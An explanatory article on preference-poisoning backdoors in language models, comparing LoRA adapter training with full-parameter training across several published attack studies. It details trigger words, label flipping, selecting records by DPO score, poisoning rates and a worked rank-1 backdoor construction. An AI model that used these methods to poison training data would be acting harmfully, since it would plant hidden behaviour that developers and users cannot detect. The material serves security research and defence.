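# LoRA adapters versus full-parameter training in preference poisoning experiments

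## What is preference poisoning, and how does training an adapter differ from training every weight?

The last stage of training a chat model usually relies on comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the developer trains the model on many thousands of these judgements. Preference poisoning is the deliberate corruption of this data. An attacker who controls a small part of it, for example as a paid annotator, alters some records so that the finished model learns behaviour the attacker wants.

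The aim is often a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a set pattern called the trigger. Without the trigger the model acts normally, so ordinary testing is likely to miss the backdoor. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wants, though they differ on how to judge a success.

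Researchers study the threat by poisoning models themselves. Many save money by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added numbers, while the model's own billions of weights stay fixed. Full-parameter training, in which every weight may change, costs far more. Whether findings from adapter training also hold for full-parameter training depends on how a poisoned record changes the model under each method.

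### One preference pair in two pipelines

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house while the neighbour is away. Response A declines to help and response B explains how to do it. An annotator marks A as chosen and B as rejected. In the formulas below, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the "loser").

The model that will learn from this record has normally been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) already, which trains it to imitate good responses. In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses the record to train a reward model. This is a second network, often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer on top, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one score, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its weights. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical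 model of comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that an annotator picks the first response. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference records, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, the loss on the pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if A scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if B scores 2 points higher. Training therefore pushes the refusal's score above the harmful answer's.

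In the next stage the language model, now the "policy" $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, writes its own responses and the reward model scores them. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

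The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It needs one more network, a value model, which predicts how much reward a response will earn. PPO compares the actual reward with the prediction to get an advantage $\hat{A}$, positive when a response turned out better than expected. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, give the quantity that PPO maximises as

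$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of the response under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The clipping removes the incentive to move $\rho$ further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in a single round, which keeps updates small.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the KL-penalised goal has an exact solution. The best policy $\pi^*$ for a reward $r$ multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

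$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a score that one can read off the policy itself:

$$s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

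The score is positive when the policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference does. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the reward yields

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both scores are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each update then makes A more likely and B less likely. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get more weight.

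### What the attacker changes

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, described an annotator who puts a secret word at the end of a harmful prompt and marks the more harmful response as the better one. Applied to the pair above, the change looks like this:

| Record | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | the question | A (declines) | B (explains how) |
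| Poisoned | the question + trigger | B (explains how) | A (declines) |

The attack changes only the prompt and the labels, leaving the text of the two responses and the loss formula the same. It succeeds against the reward model if the model still scores A above B on the plain prompt but scores B above A when the prompt contains the trigger. The model learns the first ranking from the clean records and the second from the poisoned ones. An attacker can also swap labels without adding a trigger, but those records then contradict the clean ones. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, found that version harder to carry out.

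The poisoning rate is the share of training records that the attacker has altered. Both groups used a public set of about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons, so a rate of 0.5% is roughly 212 records.

DPO trains the language model directly on the poisoned pair, raising the probability of the exact text of response B after the triggered prompt. PPO instead trains the language model on its own responses, scored by a reward model that may or may not have learned the trigger. Rando and Tramèr had to assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in the PPO stage, because otherwise the trigger might never appear in the policy's training prompts. Under PPO, both the reward model and the policy must learn the backdoor, and a researcher can choose an adapter or full-parameter training separately for each.

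Published pipelines apply LoRA at different stages, so "trained with LoRA" is an incomplete description of a PPO experiment. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) trains both the reward model and the policy through adapters. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) uses ready-made SFT and reward models and applies LoRA only in the PPO step.

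### How an adapter changes a model

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which multiplies a vector of inputs. Full-parameter training may change every entry of every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices. Their method, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original matrix $W$ fixed and uses

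$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$. The rank $r$ is a small number such as 8, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the adapter's effect. Pathmanathan and colleagues used $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 16$, so the product $BA$ was multiplied by $\alpha/r = 2$. After training, one can add the scaled product to $W$ once and store the result. The merged model has the same shape and speed as a fully trained one, and its format doesn't show that an adapter was used.

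Adapter training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the original. Full-parameter training also starts from the original model, so a poisoned pair has the same loss under both methods before the first step.

The first step already separates them. Write $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, full-parameter training changes $W$ by $-\eta G$. In the adapter, $A$ receives no gradient at first because $B$ is zero, so only $B$ moves, and the resulting change to the matrix is

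$$-\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G A^{\top}A$$

The factor $A^{\top}A$ has rank at most $r$, so it keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in the directions spanned by the rows of $A$ and discards the rest. Over a whole run, the restriction is looser than this formula implies, because later steps turn $A$ towards more useful directions and optimisers such as Adam rescale the updates. But the total change to each matrix never exceeds rank $r$.

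The saving in trainable numbers is large. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ have 32,768 each, or 65,536 together, which is one 256th as many. The same count works for a whole model. According to Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation, the 7-billion-weight version has 32 layers, with internal vectors of length 4,096 that widen to 11,008 in the feed-forward part. Each layer holds four square attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 by 11,008:

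- attention: 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 adapter weights
- feed-forward: 3 × 8 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 362,496 adapter weights
- whole model: 32 × 624,640 = 19,988,480 adapter weights

The adapters have about 20 million trainable numbers, or 0.3% of the model's 7 billion. The total depends on which matrices get adapters. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, which would give this model at most 8.4 million trainable numbers at rank 8. Two studies that both report "rank 8" may therefore have trained adapters of quite different sizes.

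### Why researchers choose adapters

Each trainable weight takes up a lot of memory because training stores several other values alongside it. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted 16 bytes per weight for the usual set-up, which mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers and uses the Adam optimiser. The weight takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. The optimiser keeps a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages computed from past gradients (4 bytes each). *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this figure.

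Training all 7 billion weights at 16 bytes each takes 112 GB of memory, more than the 80 GB on one A100, a common data-centre GPU. Adapter training freezes the original weights, which then take only 2 bytes each, or 14 GB in total. The 20 million adapter weights, at 16 bytes each, add 0.32 GB.

Preference training needs further models. DPO compares the policy with a reference, and a full-parameter run must hold that reference as a separate frozen copy. With an adapter the frozen base can do both jobs, since switching the adapter off recovers the starting model. Mintlify's *peft integration* page, which documents the TRL training library, tells users to leave the reference out for this reason. PPO needs four models: the policy and the value model, which both train, and the frozen reference and reward models. If all of them have 7 billion weights, the arithmetic comes to this:

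| Method | Every weight trained | Rank-8 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one model | 112 GB | 14.3 GB |
| DPO | 126 GB | 14.3 GB |
| PPO, four separate models | 252 GB | 56.6 GB |

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that the computer stores during a forward pass to compute gradients afterwards. Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at about 60 GB for a model of only 1.5 billion weights with long inputs and a batch of 32. Adapters do little to reduce this memory, because gradients still have to pass back through the frozen layers.

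Measurements agree reasonably well with the arithmetic. Santacroce and colleagues recorded 53.2 GB of model memory per GPU for PPO with adapters on Llama 7B. They estimated 111.8 GB per GPU for full-parameter PPO by scaling up from a smaller model, and left it out of their experiments because of "its extreme cost". The estimate is below 252 GB because their software divides the optimiser's data among eight GPUs. Sharing one base model among all four roles cut model memory with adapters further, to 15.9 GB. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, switching to LoRA reduced the hardware for PPO from eight A100s to two.

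A poisoning study multiplies these requirements because each poisoning rate, trigger and model size needs its own training run. Without adapters, a university group may be able to run only a much smaller experiment, or none at all.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An adapter can represent the backdoor if some values of $A$ and $B$ at a given rank produce the behaviour. One successful attack through an adapter proves that such values exist for that backdoor and model. A failed attack doesn't show that none exist, because training may not have found them.

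**Does LoRA learn the backdoor as readily as full-parameter training?** Testing this requires two runs on the same poisoned data, each with suitable settings, including its own learning rate. Results on ordinary tasks suggest that it might, but only indirectly. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full-parameter training on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, judged by average loss. But average loss can hide a large difference in how well two models learn a backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a wide gap of 0.5 in loss on the poisoned records would add only 0.0025 to the gap in average loss over all records.

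Even if an attack succeeds equally often on an adapter and a fully trained model, a defence may not work equally well on both. An adapter limits the change in each matrix to a few directions, and a defender who has the adapter as a separate file can remove it. Full-parameter training can spread the change over every direction and into parts of the model that adapters usually leave alone, such as the word embeddings. A defence that searches the weights for a low-rank change could therefore catch the backdoor in an adapter but miss the same behaviour in a fully trained model. A defender who uses clean fine-tuning, which tries to overwrite a backdoor by further training on unpoisoned data, must also choose whether to train an adapter or every weight.

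## Which preference poisoning studies trained adapters, and what did they find?

Of the five studies compared here, two definitely trained adapters. Pathmanathan and colleagues used LoRA throughout their DPO experiments, as did Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) in *POISONBENCH*, a benchmark that runs the same attacks on 22 models. It is unclear whether the other three studies trained adapters. Rando and Tramèr mention no adapter, rank or learning rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped preference labels in *RLHFPoison* to make a model write longer answers, and report only that they kept the default settings of a public code base. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned data in *Best-of-Venom* to make a model praise or criticise a chosen brand or group. They list learning rates and epochs but not which weights they trained.

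| Study | Models | Algorithm | Adapter or full | Rank | Learning rate | Epochs | Poisoning rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2 7B, 13B | Reward model, then PPO | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported | PPO 1; reward model unreported | 0.5–10% | Reward model affected from 0.5%, policy from about 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, 13B; OPT 6.7B | Reward model, then PPO | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported | Reward model 2, PPO 1 | 5% (also 1–20%) | 73% of answers longer than the clean model's |
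| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 3B (reward), 11B (policy) | Reward model, then best-of-N | Unreported | Unreported | 0.0003 (reward), 0.0001 (policy) | 1 per stage | 1% or 4.6% of pairs | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma, all 7B | DPO | Adapter | 8 (alpha 16) | 0.0000141 | 2–5 | 0.1–5% | Random records worked from 4–5%, selected ones from about 0.5% |
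| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, 0.5B to 32B | DPO | Adapter | 16 (alpha 16) | 0.0003 | 1 | 3% or 5% | Mentions of a target rose by 0.7 to 82 points, depending on the model |

### Poisoning through a reward model

Rando and Tramèr first fine-tuned Llama 2 on the chosen responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, including the poisoned ones. They then trained the resulting models as reward models on the harmlessness comparisons and tested each on about 2,200 held-out pairs, with and without the trigger. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the human annotator preferred, so a successful attack lowers accuracy only on prompts with the trigger.

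| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

If the trigger reversed every ranking the 7B model makes, accuracy would fall to about 27%. Poisoning 5% of the data brings accuracy close to that level. At 0.5%, accuracy still drops sharply, but the reward model scores the safer response higher in more than two out of five triggered pairs. Accuracy without the trigger barely changes at any poisoning rate. Six other trigger strings, one of them a single token, gave similar results.

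The policy was harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr used the 7B reward models to train policies of both sizes with PPO for one epoch. Each policy answered 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and a clean reward model scored the answers. The backdoor appeared in both sizes at a 5% poisoning rate and grew stronger at 10%.

The 5% figure depends on the set-up. With two epochs of PPO, poisoning 3% of the data was enough, though the backdoor was weaker than after one epoch at 5%. An attack that poisoned only prompts about murder also worked at 3%, but it carried over poorly to other topics. Supervised fine-tuning alone on data poisoned at 5% or 10% did not produce a backdoor that worked on unseen prompts.

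Wang and colleagues flipped labels so that the longer of two responses became the preferred one, and left the prompts unchanged. With 5% poisoning, LLaMA 7B gave a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of test prompts, and average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. This attack also failed at a low rate, 1%, and needed at least 3% to work. Longer PPO training strengthened the effect, as it did for Rando and Tramèr. Wang and colleagues also tried a backdoor version, in which only questions with the word "How" should get longer answers. The poisoned model gave longer answers to 70% of the questions with the trigger, but also to 54% of those without it.

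Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced PPO with best-of-N training. The policy generates 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the policy is then trained to imitate the chosen responses. They repeated this three times. Their attack is preference poisoning without a backdoor trigger. It targeted six entities, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, with either praise or criticism, on two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if mentions of the entity with the intended sentiment increased over the rounds and reached at least 10% of responses. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts to plant praise, more than 93% of the final responses contained it, while five of the twelve attempts at criticism ended at 3% or less.

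They also measured how well the reward model must learn the poison before the policy picks up the behaviour. With one exception, the policy picked it up only if the reward model preferred the poisoned response to the original chosen one in at least 82.8% of test pairs. This cut-off makes the choice of training method more important, because if an adapter learned the poison even slightly less well than full-parameter training, the reward model could end up just below the cut-off and the attack could fail.

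Baumgärtner and colleagues tested whether a reward model with fewer weights resists poisoning by replacing the 3B model with a smaller FLAN-T5. On Anthropic's data, the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the poisoned response fell from 80% to 54% when the poisoned responses contained criticism, but only from 95% to 93% when they contained praise. On a larger set of Reddit answers, the share hardly changed in either case. A smaller model differs from an adapter on a large model in many ways, so this is weak evidence about LoRA.

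### Which weights did these three studies train?

Rando and Tramèr built on Safe-RLHF, a public code base for RLHF, as did Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues had eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB each, and they write that a 13B model was the largest they could train.

The earlier memory arithmetic for PPO on 7B models gives these totals for larger ones, again leaving out activations:

- 13B, every weight trained: 468 GB
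- 30B, every weight trained: 1,080 GB
- 30B, adapters: about 240 GB

With 640 GB of memory, full-parameter training is possible for the 13B model, but the next LLaMA size, 30B, would fit only with adapters. The limit they report is therefore what one would expect from full-parameter training. But they may have stopped at 13B because they lacked computing time, not memory, and the argument applies to Rando and Tramèr only because the two groups share a code base. Both groups probably used full-parameter training.

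The launch scripts in the two groups' code would show whether they trained adapters. Rando and Tramèr also released their most important models, so anyone who has both a trained policy and the SFT model it started from can subtract one set of weight matrices from the other. If they trained an adapter, the difference in each matrix would be low-rank, even after merging.

Baumgärtner and colleagues give lists of settings that look complete and include even the dropout rate, but they mention no adapter. This also suggests that they used full-parameter training, but doesn't prove it.

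### Poisoning DPO through an adapter

Pathmanathan and colleagues trained three 7B models with DPO, using the same data and the same kind of attack as Rando and Tramèr. They used a batch size of 16 and set $\beta$ to 0.1 in most runs. They give the adapter's rank and alpha but don't say which matrices it modified, so the number of trainable weights is unknown.

Their main contribution concerns which records an attacker should poison. They compared poisoning random records with poisoning those that had the highest "DPO score". To compute the score, they first trained a model with DPO on clean data. A record's score is the gap $s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)$ under that model, which is large when the model confidently prefers $y_w$. Swapping the labels on high-scoring records most sharply contradicts what the model learns from the clean data. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks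 in the wrong order, so these records strongly influence training.

To measure the result, they had a clean reward model rate each model's answers to 200 test prompts. The poison score is the difference that the trigger makes to the rating, with higher numbers meaning more harmful answers. After five epochs the scores were:

| Model | Random, 0.5% | Selected, 0.5% | Selected, 1% | Random, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
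| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

When 0.5% of the records were poisoned, choosing them at random had no effect, while selecting them had a clear effect on all three models. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that poisoning 0.5% of records by selection achieves about as much as poisoning 4–5% at random. This is roughly true for Llama 2, but on Mistral and Gemma the selected 0.5% reached only about half the score of the random 4%. At 1%, the selected records matched or beat the random 4% on Mistral and came close on the other two models. A roughly fourfold reduction in poisoned records therefore fits the three models better than the eightfold reduction implied by comparing 0.5% with 4%.

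The attack also grew stronger with longer training. After two epochs on Llama 2, poisoning the selected 0.5% of the data produced a poison score of only 0.78. GPT-4, which rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, gave the answers an average of 2.09, compared with 1.99 for random poisoning. By the fifth epoch, the ratings were 3.42 and 2.26. Small differences in poison scores mean little, because the scores range from −0.08 to 0.67 even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, where the attack has no consistent effect. A lower $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its starting point, also made the attack stronger.

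Pathmanathan and colleagues used adapters to train both the poisoned model and the clean model with which they selected records to poison. They found that the selection depends heavily on the model. The top 0.5% of records for Mistral and Gemma had 22% in common, about 47 of 212, compared with one expected by chance. Llama 2's top records had almost no overlap with either model's.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the list of selected records also changes when the same model switches from adapter to full-parameter training. If it does, records that an attacker selects using an adapter to save compute would be less effective against a developer who trains every weight. The 0.5% result applies to an attacker who knows the developer's model and, in effect, the training method.

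Fu and colleagues set their adapters' rank and alpha both to 16, so the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ was 1, compared with 2 for Pathmanathan and colleagues. They placed adapters only on the three feed-forward matrices in each layer, which gives Llama 2 7B about 23.2 million trainable parameters. They trained for one epoch of DPO, with a learning rate 21 times higher than Pathmanathan and colleagues used. They list the lack of full-parameter runs as a limitation.

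Their first attack changed 3% of Anthropic's preference data so that a trigger sentence would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They measured success as the rise in the percentage of answers that mention the target, compared with a clean model. Averaged over the four targets, the results varied enormously:

- Qwen-1.5-14B: 81.9 points
- Llama 2 7B: 66.9 points
- Llama 2 13B: 12.0 points
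- Phi-2: 3.6 points
- Yi-1.5-9B: 0.7 points

Their second attack swapped labels on 5% of another dataset, UltraFeedback, to make the model worse in one respect when the trigger is present. It lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points on an automatic grader's scale, but honesty by less than 12 points in every model. Here too, Fu and colleagues did not poison records at random, but picked pairs that differed in the targeted quality and were close in overall quality.

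Two other tests by Fu and colleagues suggest that the low scores in the first attack did not come from a rank-16 adapter being too small to hold the backdoor. On Llama 3 8B, the Tesla attack succeeded in only 5.6% of cases with the everyday trigger "What do you think?" but in 96.6% with the out-of-place word "SUDO", using an adapter of the same size. When they moved the poisoned data from the DPO stage to supervised fine-tuning, average success on Phi-2 rose from 3.6 to 86.4 points, again with a rank-16 adapter on the same matrices. The adapter was large enough in both tests, but whether it learned the behaviour depended on the trigger in the first and the training stage in the second.

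Fu and colleagues trained Yi-1.5-9B for up to five epochs, but mentions of Tesla and Trump still rose by less than 10 points. The model may resist this attack in general, or the shared training recipe may suit it badly. A full-parameter run on the same data would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why 0.5% for DPO and 4% for PPO are not comparable

Pathmanathan and colleagues write that a backdoor requires at least 4% poisoned data with PPO but only 0.5% with DPO. The PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr, whose own estimate is about 5%. The two experiments differ in much more than the algorithm, so these figures don't show that DPO is eight times as easy to poison.

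| | PPO, 4–5% | DPO, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of records | Random | By DPO score |
| Preference training | Reward model, then 1 epoch of PPO | Up to 5 epochs of DPO |
| Weights trained | Unreported, probably all | Rank-8 adapter |
| Models | Llama 2 7B and 13B | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, all 7B |

The choice of records accounts for most of the gap. When Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned records at random, DPO also needed 4% to 5%, and they report that it was no more vulnerable than PPO to random poisoning. In their own comparison of the two algorithms, they poisoned 10% of records at random, trained the reward model and PPO for one epoch each and DPO for two, and got about equal results. Since 10% is well above the rate at which either attack starts to work, this test can't show a difference in thresholds. They describe their LoRA settings for SFT and DPO but not for PPO, so even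 this comparison may be between LoRA and full-parameter training.

Rando and Tramèr tested selective poisoning against PPO by poisoning the conversations with the largest difference in harmfulness, as scored by a clean reward model. This had no consistent advantage over random poisoning. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, the selective attack was weaker, with 49.1% accuracy on triggered prompts against 42.5% for random poisoning. At 3% it was stronger, with 29.0% accuracy against 38.2%. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the PPO pipeline's two training stages protect it from selective attacks.

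Wang and colleagues' results count against that as a general rule. They also used PPO, and carefully selecting which pairs to reverse raised their success from 57% to 73% at the same poisoning rate. They wanted longer answers rather than harmful ones, so they discarded the pairs whose reversal would most damage safety training, then picked those with the greatest difference in length. Selection can evidently still help after reward modeling and PPO if the criterion suits the goal.

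A threshold also describes these attacks only roughly. Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate between 0.01% and 5% and found that the frequency of the planted word grew roughly exponentially. For "Tesla", their fitted curves imply that each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplied the frequency by about 2.6 in Phi-2 and 4.2 in Llama 3 8B. On a curve like that, the threshold depends on how large an effect the researcher decides to count. Rando and Tramèr judged this from average ratings without a fixed cut-off, as did Pathmanathan and colleagues.

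The results also depend on the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues recorded a poison score of 4.72 for Gemma and 0.41 for Llama 2, using the same adapter settings, 4% random poisoning and two epochs of DPO for both. That difference is larger than many that people attribute to the algorithm.

The similar thresholds under random poisoning do not show that adapters and full-parameter training are equally easy to poison. DPO may be more vulnerable than PPO because it trains directly on the attacker's records, while a small adapter with a low learning rate may learn a backdoor more slowly than full-parameter training. These two effects could cancel out, giving DPO with an adapter the same threshold as full-parameter PPO.

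## Can a low-rank update hold a backdoor?

Some of the adapter attacks described above succeeded, so a low-rank update can hold at least some backdoors. The number of directions a backdoor needs depends largely on how many different things the attacker wants the model to do.

### A backdoor in one direction

Suppose a layer takes in two numbers and puts out two scores. The first input is 1 for a harmful prompt, and the second is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger. The outputs are a score for refusing and a score for complying, and the model does whichever scores higher. Let

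$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad t=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad u=\begin{pmatrix}-4\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

A plain harmful prompt is $(1,0)$ and its triggered version is $(1,1)$. The original layer gives both of them the scores $(3,0)$, so the model refuses. Now add the matrix $ut^\top$, which has rank 1. For any input $x$,

$$(W+ut^\top)\,x = Wx + u\,(t^\top x)$$

The number $t^\top x$ measures how much of the trigger direction the input contains. For the plain prompt it is 0, so the scores stay at $(3,0)$. For the triggered prompt it is 1, so the scores become $(-1,4)$ and the model complies. A rank-1 adapter can store this backdoor exactly, with $B=u$, $A=t^\top$ and a scaling factor of 1.

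Training tends to produce low-rank updates. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a theorem by Irie and colleagues that a linear layer trained by gradient descent equals its starting weights plus a sum of rank-one matrices, each combining one training input with its error signal. The poisoned prompts differ but all contain the trigger, so the trigger's part of the sum keeps growing.

The backdoor can activate without the trigger when clean inputs overlap with $t$. A harmful prompt of $(1,0.5)$ contains half of the trigger direction, so the update shifts its scores by half of $u$, to $(1,2)$, and the model complies. With these numbers, the model complies with any harmful prompt that contains more than 0.375 of the trigger direction.

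A different rank-one update can sometimes fix this. If every plain harmful prompt is $(1,0.5)$, replacing $t$ with $v=(-0.5,1)$ gives $v^\top x=0$ for the plain prompt and 1 for the triggered one, $(1,1.5)$. But if the clean data contain both $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.5)$, no replacement works. These two prompts differ by $0.5t$, so a linear update that leaves the layer's output unchanged for both must also have no effect on the trigger. Full-parameter training of this layer would have the same limit. Real networks can get around it because the nonlinear steps between their layers can block a weak signal and pass a strong one.

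Rank limits the attacker when different triggers must cause different behaviours. If a second trigger $t_2$ should also switch off refusals, the update $u(t+t_2)^\top$ works for both triggers and still has rank 1. If $t_2$ should make the model praise a brand instead, it has to raise a different output score. A rank-one update can change the outputs only along $u$, so the attacker needs a second direction. If the triggers are linearly independent, the smallest sufficient rank is the number of linearly independent output changes.

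### One general behaviour or many specific facts

Rando and Tramèr's backdoor requires roughly the same change on every harmful prompt, which is to stop refusing. Research on refusal suggests that this change involves only a few directions in the model's activations, the vectors that pass through it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), yet steering the model along any of them had much the same effect. Both studies examined activations, not weight updates, but an update to one matrix that only has to push activations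 along five directions needs a rank of at most five.

Experiments with rank-1 adapters support the same conclusion. "Emergent misalignment" occurs when a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues produced it with a rank-1 adapter in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) by training a single rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B on risky answers to financial questions. They then asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. The share of harmful answers rose sharply early in training.

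This behaviour has no trigger, so it shows that one direction can change a model broadly, but not that it can do so only when a trigger is present. The adapter also had an unusually large scaling factor of 256, compared with 2 for Pathmanathan and colleagues. Some of the results were fragile. At first, a few dozen safe examples seemed to stop the harmful answers permanently, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, more training on risky advice brought the harmful answers back.

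A backdoor that stores many unrelated facts, such as a different false answer for each of a thousand names, needs more capacity. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) describes how a matrix can store such facts as a sum of rank-one terms, one per fact. The input vectors overlap, so each lookup also picks up noise from the other facts. According to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026), if the right answer scores about 1, each wrong answer's score has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}/d$, where $n$ is the number of facts and $d$ is the width of the matrix.

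For a matrix of width 4,096 and 630,000 facts, that standard deviation is 0.19. The highest of 630,000 random wrong scores is about 5.2 standard deviations above zero, or about 1. This is about the same as the correct answer's score, so some wrong answers start to score higher than the correct one. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) derives the same limit, $n\log n = d^2/2$, and shows how it changes with rank. At a quarter of full rank, the constant multiplying $d^2$ falls from 0.50 to 0.31, and the matrix can still store about 400,000 facts. These formulas are exact only for very large matrices and assume that rank is a fixed fraction of width, so they don't give a figure for a rank-8 adapter.

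### How much an adapter can store

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the capacity of real adapters. They trained them to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so that every sequence contains exactly 704 bits of information. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so if the trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the difference must be information stored during training. On a small model with 2.2 million weights, they found:

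| What they trained | Trainable weights | Bits stored per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank 5, feed-forward only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank 3, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Rank 8, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |

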